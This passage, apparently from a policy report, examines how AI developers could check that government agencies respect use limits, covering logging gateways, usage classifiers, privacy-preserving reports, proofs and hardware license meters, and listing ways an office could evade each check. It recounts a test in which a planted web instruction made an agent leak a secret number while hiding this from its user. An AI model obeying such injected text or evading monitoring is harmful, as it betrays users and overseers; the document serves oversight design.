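The gateway also has to be the only way in or out. On a closed network, the analysts are often in the same building as the servers, so the gateway would have to stand between the servers and the analysts' terminals. Somebody would also have to make sure nobody connected a laptop behind it. The paper leaves that physical monitoring, and the problem of undeclared computers, to others. On a government site, whoever did the monitoring would work for the agency.

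#### Accounting for all the computing capacity

Cankaya, who is also the gateway paper's first author, wrote the system overview as a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. The overview describes a design that combines similar network taps with checks on how much of the hardware's capacity the declared work accounts for. For example, eight chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could produce 1.38 billion tokens in a day. If the log accounts for 400 million, the other 71 percent of the capacity was either idle or used for hidden work.

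In a busy commercial data center, the unexplained share might be too small to matter much. But a military system needs spare capacity for a crisis and may be idle most nights, so a large unexplained share would prove nothing. Cankaya suggests a partial solution in which inspectors fill all of a server's free memory with random data that can't be compressed, then ask for random pieces of it under a deadline. A server that had secretly kept room for a second model would have to fetch the missing pieces from another machine, which takes one or two microseconds, compared with about a tenth of a microsecond from its own memory. Filling the memory of a group of servers takes tens of minutes, so inspectors could do this only occasionally. Nobody has yet shown that a probe on the network can reliably tell one server's memory from another's. The accounting is also only a sketch, and it depends on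 unpublished work by other researchers that Cankaya is waiting for.

The system assumes tight physical security, including continuous monitoring of who enters the data center, sensors for stray radio signals and random inspections of the equipment. Two rival states might accept this in exchange for the same access to each other's sites, but an agency buying software gets nothing comparable in return from its supplier.

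The three remedies would catch different ways of avoiding the log:

| What the office does | Key released only to the logging program | Gateway | Capacity accounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches off the logger on the main server | Model cannot start | Finds traffic with no log entry | Finds work with no log entry |
| Copies the encrypted weights to another building | Copy is useless | Misses it | Misses it |
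| Extracts the weights and runs them in the same data center | Misses it | Finds the traffic | Finds the work, if idle time is small |
| Extracts the weights and runs them in another building | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

For most agencies, releasing the key only to the logging program is the best first step, because it covers every building and needs no foreign equipment on the network. A gateway would be worth adding in a commercial cloud region, where the cloud company could install and guard it. Neither measure would catch an office that extracts the weights and runs them at an undeclared site, though a whistleblower or some trace of the use outside the computer might reveal it.

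### A precedent: hashed records of attacks

Using a weapon can itself leave such a trace. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed hashed records to enforce a treaty against weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. They argued that inspecting a weapon's software would be both too intrusive and futile, since switching a software setting might make a remotely controlled drone autonomous. They proposed that inspectors instead check after an attack whether a person had ordered it.

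Under their proposal, the control station records what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. The state keeps this record, while a "glass box", whose hardware and software are open to inspection, stores a hash of it with the time of the order. Inspectors from a treaty organization periodically visit to collect the hashes. If they later doubt that a person controlled a particular attack, they can ask the state for the record and check it against the hash. The hashes need no salt because nobody could guess the contents of a video.

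The design also tests whether the records are complete. A second glass box on the weapon detects each launch or shot and stores the time. Immediately after the order, the control station sends the order's hash to the weapon, where the second box stores it. A shot with no matching hash, or with an order timed after the shot, would need explaining. An agency could use a model in secret, but unless it had tampered with the box, it would have difficulty firing a missile without the weapon's sensor detecting the launch.

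Altmann updated the scheme in *Verification Is Possible* (2024). The treaty organization would wait until a record no longer mattered to the fighting, probably for months but not much more than a year. It would choose attacks to check at random or because something looked suspicious, such as a reaction too fast for a human or a swarm with more independent groups than the available operators could control. Armed forces already routinely record their remote attacks, so Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible and sees political will as the main obstacle. The ways of cheating still need systematic study, and nobody knows whether states would hand over the records. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that serious effort could make it possible to verify rules for AI data centers within a few years, but that detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons face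 "severe political challenges".

A developer could use much of this to check a limit on autonomous weapons. The model's log would hold hashes of the proposed target and the human approval, and a cleared inspector could compare both with the weapon's record of when it fired. The video would be better evidence of a real review than the time between proposal and approval, although it could not show what the officer was thinking. A limit on domestic surveillance is harder to check this way because a database search, unlike a missile launch, involves no physical event that a separate sensor could record.

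## Usage reports that leave the content behind

An inspector who opens log entries will read some of the agency's prompts, which the agency may not allow. A usage report avoids this problem because a classifier processes every prompt inside the classified system, and the developer receives only a verdict, a count or a short summary. Claude Gov's monitor already records risk scores, but they don't leave the classified system.

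Two developers announced similar systems for businesses in 2026. OpenAI promises some customers that it will not keep their prompts, but serious misuse may become visible only across many requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across related requests while the customer keeps the content. If the software finds a risk, OpenAI's staff see only the alert's category and severity. According to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a buyers' guide from the consultancy Convective, the system encrypts the requests it needs for this and keeps them in the customer's own storage for 30 days.

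Anthropic at first required business customers of its newest models to let it keep their data for 30 days, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* later announced an alternative in which customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software analyzes the data for signs of serious misuse and sends any flags directly to the customer.

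A bank worried about stolen passwords or a rogue employee would want to receive the flags itself. But when the flags are used to check a use limit, it matters a great deal who gets them. If an agency's leaders approved the forbidden use, they would learn nothing new from a flag sent to the agency. If a single office were hiding the use from the rest of the agency, a flag sent to the agency's inspector general might expose it. The developer can learn something only if some version of the result reaches it, as it does in OpenAI's system.

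### What a count of flags can show

Suppose an agency sends a million prompts in a month and 10 of them are forbidden. The classifier catches 90 percent of forbidden prompts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of permitted ones:

true flags = 10 × 0.9 = 9

false flags = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The agency reports 1,009 flags, of which fewer than one in a hundred are real violations. The developer could not tell from this total alone that anything was wrong, because a month without violations would produce about 1,000 flags. Chance would typically move that number up or down by about 32, the square root of 1,000. The agency would have to send about 70 forbidden prompts to add 63 flags, or twice the typical variation.

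Even that assumes the developer knows the exact false-alarm rate, which depends on the agency's work. If a crisis gave analysts slightly more material that looks suspicious and the rate rose from 0.10 to 0.11 percent, the report would contain 100 more flags even with no violations.

A better classifier would help a lot. The table is based on the same 10 forbidden prompts and 90 percent catch rate, and on a person taking two minutes to read each flagged prompt.

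| Permitted prompts wrongly flagged | False flags | True flags | Share of flags that are true | Time to read them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% | 334 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% | 34 hours |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9 | 8% | 3.6 hours |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9 | 47% | 38 minutes |

Simply raising the score at which the classifier flags a prompt would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss more violations.

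Counts are much better at revealing large-scale misuse. If 50,000 of the million prompts were forbidden and the classifier caught only a tenth of them, there would be about 6,000 flags in total, six times the usual number. But the classifier would have to examine all of an account's requests together to recognize mass surveillance.

### Who may look at the flagged prompts

Somebody has to read the flagged prompts to separate the nine violations from the thousand false alarms. In this example, one person could do it in less than a week each month.

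The developer's own staff would have the least reason to overlook a violation. Under Anthropic's 30-day rule for businesses, its reviewers can read some stored data, and Anthropic records every access in a log that the reviewers cannot change. On a classified system, these reviewers would need security clearances. The agency might still object to them reading flagged prompts, because those would probably include some of its most sensitive work.

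Many of Anthropic's business customers insisted on using their own reviewers because strict rules govern who may see legal files or drug safety reports. An intelligence agency would have a stronger reason to insist, but its reviewers would work for the organization they were checking. An inspector general's office would be a reasonable compromise, because its staff can hold clearances and do not report to the office that sent the prompts.

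The developer could then receive the number of flags reviewed and the number of violations confirmed. Another cleared person could check the reviewers by rereading a random sample of the flags they had dismissed and using the log's commitments to confirm that nobody had swapped the prompts. If the reviewers had wrongly dismissed all nine violations, rereading 100 of the 1,009 flags would have about a 61 percent chance of uncovering at least one.

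Disputes over alerts would be harder to settle with an agency than with a business. An OpenAI customer that disagrees with an alert can choose to share the relevant prompts, but an agency usually can't show secret material to a developer, so the contract would need to name an arbitrator with a security clearance. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges of private safety monitoring.

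### Recording each disclosure before it leaves

The agency also needs to know exactly what the developer's software sends out. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, propose a rule they call "confine or declare". Software in an enclave must keep everything it derives from a user's data inside, unless it first records what it will send out, to whom and why. They built a system called CORDE to enforce the rule. It is meant for commercial services, but each party has a rough equivalent in a classified deployment:

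| Party in CORDE | Rough equivalent | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| User | The agency | Its own prompts and answers, and a record of everything derived from them that went to anyone else |
| Service provider | The developer | Reports addressed to it, in the same words that the user sees |
| Outside service, such as a search engine | Another system on the classified network | The requests sent to it |
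| Operator of the machines | The agency's technicians or a cloud company | Encrypted data |

A disclosure goes through these steps:

1. Before sending a prompt, the user's program checks by attestation that the expected software is running. It also learns which ledger, a tamper-evident log in a separate enclave, the software will use.
2. The software labels the prompt with the user's identity. Everything it computes from the prompt, such as a summary or a search query, carries the same label.
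3. To send labeled data to anyone but the user, the software writes a declaration with the exact contents, the recipient and the reason.
4. The ledger stores the declaration, gives it the next number in that user's series and confirms that it has done so.
5. The software sends the data once, to the named recipient only. Without the ledger's confirmation, it sends nothing.
6. The user later requests the records and includes a nonce. The ledger signs the nonce and the latest number in the series, say 47, and the user checks that records 1 to 47 are all present and have valid signatures.

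CORDE gives each ledger its own key to stop a provider from recording a disclosure in one ledger and showing the user a different one. The user learns the key in step 1 and checks it again in step 6.

Shiina and colleagues measured how much time the declarations add on AppWorld, a set of tasks in which an AI agent uses imitations of services such as Amazon and Spotify. They ran 723 tasks with and without declarations, using a model with 32 billion parameters on one Nvidia H100. The agent contacted outside services about 18.5 times per task, and each declaration took 43 milliseconds. The average task took 154.34 seconds with declarations, 0.44 percent longer than the 153.66 seconds without them. The agent behaved identically and completed 96 tasks in both runs.

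The receiving servers recorded 13,402 requests, and each matched exactly one declaration. When the researchers made the ledger fail, the software held back the requests, and the retrieval program rejected altered, missing and outdated records. The ledger could handle 877 declarations a second, far more than a monthly usage report would need.

They also demonstrated how a provider could investigate an incident without reading the conversation. An invented user gave the agent a reference number and told it to keep the number secret. The user then asked for a cafe's opening hours, and the cafe's web page contained a malicious instruction to send the number to another address. The agent sent the number and told the user only the opening hours, but the declaration revealed the leak. The user sent the provider a summary without the number, and a separate investigating agent read the whole conversation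 inside the enclave. Its report traced the instruction to the web page and left out the number.

An investigating agent like this could review a flagged prompt on a classified system. But the model itself controlled what was left out of its report. If the report had included the secret number, CORDE would have recorded the leak without preventing it. A company may be able to accept that, but an agency needs to prevent leaks because it can't undo them.

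Shiina and colleagues considered making the software wait for the user's acknowledgment before every disclosure, but decided against it because agents need to work while their users are offline. A monthly report can wait for approval, so an agency should require an official to read and approve each declaration before anything leaves the system.

CORDE also leaves several problems open. A provider could declare encrypted text that only it can read, or hide information in the wording of a harmless-looking report. Shiina and colleagues assume that it won't, because the record would remain for others to examine, which makes their provider much like a covert violator. They leave leaks through message timing out of their analysis, and they do not limit how much many small disclosures could reveal in total. If enough of the ledger's machines crash, the records can become unavailable. The tests do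 not formally prove security, and users must still trust the chipmaker and whoever reviewed the code.

CORDE also does not cover data combined from several users, and an agency's monthly count combines data from thousands of people. CORDE could treat the whole agency as one user, but it would then no longer separate secret programs whose staff are not allowed to see each other's work.

CORDE shows the agency that nothing left without a record, but it solves only part of the developer's problem because it doesn't show that every violation produced a report.

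### How much a report can reveal

A fixed format limits what a report can leak, even if the software that writes it is malicious. A yes-or-no verdict each month carries at most 12 bits a year, so leaking a 256-bit key would take more than 21 years. The report must also arrive on a fixed date. If the software could skip a report, each month would have three possible outcomes, and a year could carry about 19 bits.

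The developer learns little from such a verdict. For the classifier in the example, the answer to "Did it flag anything?" would be yes every month. "Did a reviewer confirm a violation?" is a better question, but a yes could mean one analyst's mistake or a program covering thousands of people. A report could instead give the number of confirmed violations as zero, 1 to 10, 11 to 100, or more than 100. That would carry 2 bits a month, or 24 a year, and the developer could tell an isolated error from a large program.

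The number of bits in a report measures how much information it contains, but not how sensitive that information is. A single bit could reveal whether an agency used the model in a particular operation.

#### Hiding single entries with noise

Differential privacy is a way to publish totals without revealing much about any single entry. The software adds random noise to each total, chosen so that adding or removing one entry would barely change the probability of any result. Formally, for any two logs A and B that differ in one entry, and any set S of possible reports,

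P(report on A is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(report on B is in S) + δ

Smaller values of ε give stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. For a count of flags with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, the standard method typically changes the count by about 3. Even an outsider who knew every other entry in the log couldn't tell with much confidence whether the classifier had flagged a particular prompt, because that flag would change the probability of any given report by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. The developer would lose almost no information, since a count of 1,009 already varies by about 32 from chance.

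However, totals can reveal how busy an agency is, even if the report leaves out the number of prompts. If the classifier wrongly flags one permitted prompt in 1,000, a reader who sees 1,000 flags can infer that there were about a million prompts, and if the next month's report shows 2,000 flags, that the workload has doubled. Noise of about 3 is too small to hide this. To give an operation that involved 5,000 prompts the same protection as a single entry, the noise would have to be 5,000 times larger, or about 14,000, which would make the count useless.

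The agency could instead report the percentage of prompts that were flagged, which may stay the same even if the workload doubles. But an office could then hide its violations by sending the model a million harmless prompts to lower the percentage. A cleared inspector could keep the true totals, and the developer could receive only a broad range, several months later.

#### Google's private usage insights

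*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind that Google already uses. The system shows Google which topics people record in the Recorder app for its Pixel phones, without letting its staff read the transcripts.

Each phone encrypts its data and attaches a policy listing the programs allowed to process it. A key service in an enclave releases the decryption key only to those programs, which also run in enclaves. One of them uses Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, to sort each transcript by topic. The software then resets the model so that nothing carries over to the next transcript. Another program counts the transcripts on each topic and applies differential privacy, and analysts see only the noisy totals. The key service tracks how often each upload has contributed to a result, because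 repeated reports could weaken the privacy protection.

Outsiders can inspect the code, which Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* says is open source. This is stronger protection than asking a model to write summaries without personal details. Google Research's *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* calls relying on such instructions heuristic and notes that it may not keep working as models change.

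Google's system is good evidence that a model can classify private text in an enclave and release only totals. However, Cheu and colleagues assume that the chipmaker and Google do not work together, and the system does not yet protect against leaks through timing or the length of encrypted data. Each phone also contributes its own data, and Recorder's users are not trying to hide a forbidden topic from Google, whereas an agency would be reporting on itself and might try to hide one.

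Differential privacy also hides isolated events, which may be the ones a developer cares about most. A topic that appears in only one transcript may not show up in the results at all, so one request that breaks a use limit, such as one to plan an unlawful strike, could go unnoticed. Noisy totals are therefore better for detecting mass surveillance than for detecting a single misuse.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a count

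A usage report could come with a mathematical proof that its count is correct, instead of a chip's signature. The agency would already have given the developer the root of its log, and both sides would know the hash of the classifier. The agency would then prove, without revealing any prompts, that the classifier produces 1,009 flags when run on the entries behind that root. If the agency ran a different classifier or changed an entry, it could not feasibly construct a valid proof.

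This would avoid relying on the chipmaker, because a valid proof is convincing no matter which machine produced it. The agency could also write the proving software itself, so it would not have to trust a program from the developer.

The main obstacle has been the time it takes to produce a proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, an earlier system, on a model with 7 billion parameters. One proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check. But proving times are falling quickly. *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a researcher's note on a talk, reports that proving a token from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, takes 1.5 seconds, down from 3,600 seconds three years earlier.

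*Sable* (2026) compares the latest systems by proving time per parameter per token, in picoseconds (trillionths of a second). The last column gives the total proving time, at these rates, for a classifier with 8 billion parameters that reads a million prompts of 1,000 tokens each.

| System | Picoseconds per parameter and token | Hides the prompt? | A million prompts on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
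| zkLLM | 30.2 | Designed to hide the weights | 7.7 years |
| Sable | 0.48 to 0.75 | Not yet | 44 to 69 days |
| FlashProve | 0.56 | Yes | 52 days |

Part of the improvement comes from the systems running on different GPUs, and the figures for Sable and FlashProve are for larger models. If FlashProve's rate holds for a small classifier, two GPUs could prove a month's verdicts within the month. For a main model that uses 50 billion parameters per token, proving a million requests of 1,000 tokens each would take about eleven GPUs for a month. That is roughly fifty times the computing needed to run the model itself at 2,000 tokens a second. An agency could reasonably prove all of the classifier's verdicts and only a sample of the main model's answers.

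Long documents are harder to handle because the work of proving grows faster than the length of the text. FlashProve's figure is for 1,024 tokens. The start-up Attestable, which announced its own proofs in August 2026, limits them to 16,000 tokens at a time, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. An analyst may attach much longer files.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also proposes a check that needs less computation. The machine takes about 6 milliseconds to commit to every intermediate value of its calculation, and later discloses a few that the checker picks. Those values might reveal something about the prompt, so the checker would have to stay inside the classified system.

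A zero-knowledge proof would also be awkward to release. The zkLLM proof was 183 kilobytes of random-looking data, or about 1.5 million bits, compared with one bit for a verdict. No official could read it to check for hidden secrets. The agency would have to either trust its own proving software or let a verifier inside the system check the proof and send out only the result. With the second option, the developer would have to trust that verifier.

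### Lessons from nuclear warheads

Arms-control specialists have long worked on a similar problem. An inspector might measure the radiation an object gives off to confirm that it is a nuclear warhead, but detailed measurements could reveal the weapon's design. An information barrier lets the inspector check the object without seeing those measurements. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) defines it as technology and procedures that keep the host country's secrets from the inspecting side while helping to assure that side that the result is accurate. In the simplest form, according to the UK government (2010), a device compares the detector's data with agreed criteria and shows only pass or fail.

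Both sides have to trust this device. The host must be sure that it contains no hidden memory or transmitter, and the inspector must be sure that it doesn't show "pass" for a fake warhead. *Information barriers and authentication*, from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, calls the inspector's concern the "authentication problem".

MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, likewise stress that both parties need to trust the same measurement system. This is difficult because each party's checks interfere with the other's. Once the system has measured a warhead, the host won't want the inspector to take the system apart, because it may have stored secret information. But if the host has sole access to the system before the measurement, the inspector may suspect tampering.

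*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* proposes one solution, in which the host builds the hardware that handles secret data and the inspector writes the program that runs on it. Each side supplies its own unit for receiving the unclassified result. The host knows that its own hardware has no hidden transmitter, and the inspector knows what the program is supposed to do.

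This idea applies well to AI usage reports. The agency could supply the server and its only outbound connection, while the developer supplied the classifier and the program that writes the report. Each side could receive the result on its own simple device, so neither could later dispute what the report contained. The developer, like the inspector, would still have to worry that the host's hardware might not run the program faithfully. Attestation is meant to address that on an AI server, but a chip that a state has physically attacked might produce a false attestation.

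Another approach is to make several identical devices. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes another home to dismantle. The host can't know in advance which device to tamper with, and the dismantled one has never been near a warhead. An agency and a developer could do the same with a cheap device that passes on reports. This would be harder with AI servers, which cost far more and are much more difficult to examine.

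Some physicists propose checking nuclear warheads without recording their secret design information. Philippe and Glaser (2014) describe a physical zero-knowledge check that uses detectors with no electronics. In this kind of check, the host secretly loads the detectors in advance so that a genuine warhead brings them all to the same total, while a fake leaves them uneven. The inspector can tell the two apart but learns nothing about the warhead's design. R&D World describes a newer method, CONFIDANTE, which does not need detectors loaded with secret information. A usage classifier has no obvious equivalent, because it has to read the prompt to judge it.

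The larger difference is that the parties to a treaty can agree beforehand on which measurements indicate a warhead, whereas a classifier has to apply a disputed term such as "surveillance" to a million different prompts. The parties can also repeat a doubtful measurement, but running the classifier again would give the same doubtful answer. An information barrier can't detect a warhead that the host never presents, just as a usage report can't count prompts sent to a second copy of the model.

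### What business records can show

A company can sometimes detect misuse without any report from inside the customer's system. Microsoft did this in 2025, when it examined the Israeli military's use of its Azure cloud service without reading the military's data.

Microsoft (2025) announced in May that it had found "no evidence to date" that the Israeli military had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza. It had interviewed dozens of employees, reviewed documents and hired an outside firm to gather more facts. On August 6, the Guardian reported that an Israeli unit was using Azure to store phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms forbid such use, so the company opened another review.

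Smith (2025), Microsoft's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* on September 25 that the reviewers had never accessed the customer's content. They had used Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including evidence of how much Azure storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and of its use of AI services. Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services.

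The two reviews covered different questions, so the September findings do not show that the May statement was false. But they suggest that business records are better for testing a specific accusation than for discovering a violation. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. Once the newspaper had described a large store of phone calls, Microsoft knew which bills to check. Without that lead, a defense ministry's heavy use of storage might have seemed normal.

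Recorded calls also take up a lot of space. A million five-minute calls a day, at half a megabyte a minute, would add 2.5 terabytes daily. A model that profiles people from text would be much less visible in the bills.

The review was also slower than the customer's reaction. According to Guardian reporting excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud. The main collection had apparently been gone for weeks when Microsoft ended the services.

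A developer whose model runs on a system the customer controls would have fewer records than Microsoft did. It might have contracts, invoices, and requests for technical help or for changes to the model's behavior. A request for help processing millions of personal profiles would be worth asking the agency about. In a classified cloud region, the cloud company would hold the most useful evidence, such as how much storage and computing each office paid for, but secrecy rules might prevent it from sharing this with the developer. On an air-gapped government machine, no outside company would have such records. Microsoft could also switch off the services because it ran the cloud, but a developer that has handed over its weights would need another way to cut off access.

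## Licensed-use counters and expiring keys

A developer that has handed over its weights could still track how much they are used with a licensed-use counter. A count reveals much less than a classifier's verdicts, so an agency may be more willing to release it. The model also eventually stops if nobody renews the license, which gives the developer a form of control that logs and reports don't provide.

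### How a license feeds the meter

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a simple version in detail. It would let a regulator disable smuggled AI chips through a firmware update, without new hardware. The license is a small file that contains a number of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work), the identity of one chip and a license number. The regulator signs the file with a private key, and the chip's firmware contains the matching public key. The chip then follows these steps:

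1. At start-up, it looks for a stored license. It checks the signature, the chip's identity and whether the license number is higher than any it has used before.
2. It records the license number in protected memory and adds the allowance to its meter.
3. The meter counts down with every clock cycle.
4. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another license. If it finds none, it refuses to compute.

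Petrie's sample license allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about six days on a chip running at 1.8 billion cycles a second.

Nobody should be able to roll back the record of used licenses. Petrie suggests storing it in tiny fuses on the chip, which change permanently when the chip blows them. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. If it had 100 and blew one per license, they would run out in less than two years with six-day licenses, or in about eight years with monthly ones.

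Stopping the whole chip suits a regulator, but a developer needs a way to stop only its own model, because an agency may run other suppliers' models on the same hardware. The developer could put a token counter in the enclave with the model and the classifier, and keep the running balance in a jointly controlled hardware security module. The license could then specify a number of tokens, an end date, the hashes of the approved model and classifier, and the servers that may run them.

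When the license ends, the approved software erases the key and the decrypted weights, and the module does not release the key again. This is called expiry, but the key itself would still decrypt the weights. An office that had already extracted the key or the weights by attacking the hardware could ignore the license.

### Renewal across the air gap

Numbered licenses can be renewed without taking anything out of the classified system. The developer writes the next license to a disc, and the agency's staff inspect it and carry it in. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also suggests sending licenses through a data diode, a link whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction.

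A license can also require an update. Petrie and Aarne propose that each license specify the oldest software version that may keep running. A developer that had fixed a faulty classifier could then make the fix a condition of the next license. But an agency with a three-month license could ignore the fix for up to three months, so shorter licenses mean faster updates but more work for couriers.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a different way to renew licenses. The chip generates a fresh random number and accepts only a license issued for that number, so nobody can reuse an old license, even by tampering with the chip's memory. This is a drawback for a classified site because the random numbers have to leave it. The design puts thousands of separate meters on each chip, each with its own 128-bit number. With 10,000 meters, the agency would have to release 160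 kilobytes of random-looking data per chip for each renewal, and checking that data for hidden secrets would be as hard as checking a zero-knowledge proof.

### Expiry, dead clocks and restored backups

When a license runs out, the chip can stop or slow down. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) describes a RAND proposal in which an unlicensed chip runs at 1 percent of its normal performance. At that speed, an answer that usually takes 10 seconds would take about 17 minutes, which is little better than stopping. An early warning that the license is about to run out would help an agency more.

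A power cut can have the same effect as expiry, because in both of Petrie's designs a chip that loses power also loses its unused allowance. The firmware version can store spare licenses, so it loses only the rest of the current one. The embedded version restarts from zero and needs a license signed for a new random number. Unless someone on site could sign licenses, an air-gapped site would have no model until a courier returned with one.

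A license that ends on a certain date needs a clock that the agency cannot set. If the clock's battery dies, the device can no longer determine whether the license has ended. If the device then stops running, a dead battery can leave a headquarters without its model, but if it keeps running, an office can avoid the expiry date by removing the battery. One compromise would be for the module to store the latest time it has recorded, reject any earlier time, and rely on the token allowance alone until a technician replaces the clock.

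Counting cycles avoids the need for a clock, but the count stops while the chip is off. Petrie and Aarne warn that an operator could secretly leave chips unused to save up allowance, and suggest requiring usage reports to prevent this.

Restoring a backup is a routine repair, but it can reset a badly designed usage counter to an earlier value. Suppose a license allows 8 billion tokens and the model has used 5 billion, but last night's backup shows only 4.7 billion. If the balance is in an ordinary file, restoring the backup gives the agency 300 million extra tokens, and an office could do this every day. As Petrie points out, signing the file would not help, because the old copy also has a valid signature. If the module keeps the balance, the restored server has 3 billion tokens left, whatever its own files contain. However, its log will be missing the last 300 million tokens of use, so the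 agency needs a second copy of the log, or a legitimate repair will look like a deletion.

### Metering in ordinary software

Businesses already use meters like these. Cisco's *Information About Smart Licensing Using Policy* describes how the company's network equipment records which licenses a customer is using and signs the reports. By default, customers with subscriptions must report every 90 days. Cisco designed the system not to interrupt a network, so most licenses need no permission before use. The exceptions include export-controlled features such as high-speed encryption, which need an authorization code.

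Cisco lets customers with air-gapped networks run a license server on their own premises and exchange signed files with the company by hand. At a completely isolated site, staff can instead copy a reservation code into the device, which then needs no regular contact with Cisco. The company collects license types, device identities and quantities.

Microsoft's "disconnected containers" are closer to what an AI developer would need. These packages run AI services such as speech recognition, translation and document reading without an internet connection. Microsoft says that the license file also serves as the key that decrypts parts of the package, and that the software records how much the customer uses each month. The customer pays for a full calendar year in advance, so Microsoft's income depends less on the accuracy of those records. The records are stored in a folder on the customer's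 own machine, which is adequate for billing but makes them weak evidence if the customer wants to hide its usage. Microsoft also says that the containers have no compliance certifications, so an agency deciding whether to accredit them would have none to rely on.

These products show that signed licenses, offline renewal and usage counts that record no content are practical. Protecting the counter from the machine's owner is harder.

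### Chip designs and how close they are

Petrie's embedded design tries to solve this problem by putting many meters, or "security blocks", on each chip. Each block controls a small but essential part of the chip's work and switches that part off if there is no valid license. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 percent of an Nvidia H100's transistors. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The blocks contain only public keys, so an attacker could not steal a secret key from them.

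The main goal, however, is to stop a secret project with perhaps a billion dollars from using 10,000 or more chips without authorization. Petrie treats a state with physical access as a more ambitious threat. An office that wants to break a use limit might need only a few dozen chips, and could put much more effort into each one.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first part of a three-part study that the British research funder ARIA commissioned, proposes moving the usage counter out of the AI chip and into a separate "guarantee processor". This processor would sit between the chip and the outside world, with both inside a tamper-proof enclosure. It could read the data and instructions passing in and out, check them against agreed rules, and sign a receipt without revealing the data or instructions. Its design would be open source, so an agency and a developer could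 both examine it.

Together, the receipts can account for a month's work. An agency with eight chips has 5,760 chip-hours in a 30-day month. The receipts might show 2,300 hours running the agreed model and 3,400 hours idle or switched off, leaving 60 hours to explain. This would be a big improvement on the network taps in Cankaya's design, which cannot easily distinguish idle chips from chips doing hidden work.

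Adding up computation is harder than adding up hours, because chips pass results back and forth. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a chip that performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back labeled 3,000. If the first chip adds that 3,000 to its own 2,000, it counts its own operations twice and gets 5,000 instead of 3,000. They propose keeping a separate count for each chip and passing along the whole list, which would take up about 30 megabytes for a million chips.

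Licensed-use counters and expiring keys are not ready for classified servers. In 2024, Petrie estimated that a firmware-only proof of concept might take three months and that deployment might be possible within a year. He based this on public documents, from which the H100 appeared to have the necessary security features already. In April 2026, Ansari still rated both on-chip metering and hardware off switches as requiring research and development, a category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. The H100 does count its operations, memory accesses and power use, but Nvidia designed those counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat.

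According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, projects working on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees received about $4 million in November 2024, and developers demonstrated an early prototype the same month. Petrie and Aarne describe a prototype that measures a chip's power use, which is far from a sealed processor that can check all the chip's work. They estimate that chips with built-in guarantees would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones at the frontier of AI development, counting from when a manufacturer started work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that much of the world's computing capacity will remain outside any such scheme during the transition.

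A developer with one government contract could require the new chips for that deployment without waiting for the old ones to go out of use. Until someone makes the new chips, its best option is a token counter in an enclave, which would have the usual physical weaknesses of enclaves.

### What a count can reveal

Suppose 1,000 analysts each use 200,000 tokens a day, and an office also wants to screen the records of 100 million people. The table uses assumed figures to compare the token volumes.

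| Use | Calculation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A normal 30-day month | 1,000 analysts × 200,000 tokens × 30 days | 6 billion |
| Screening personal records | 100 million records × 500 tokens | 50 billion |
| Translating captured documents | 25 million pages × 2,000 tokens | 50 billion |
| One targeting decision | A single request and answer | 5,000 |

If the office did all the screening in one month, the total would rise from 6 billion tokens to 56 billion, more than nine times the normal amount. The developer could notice this increase without a classifier that recognizes surveillance in individual prompts.

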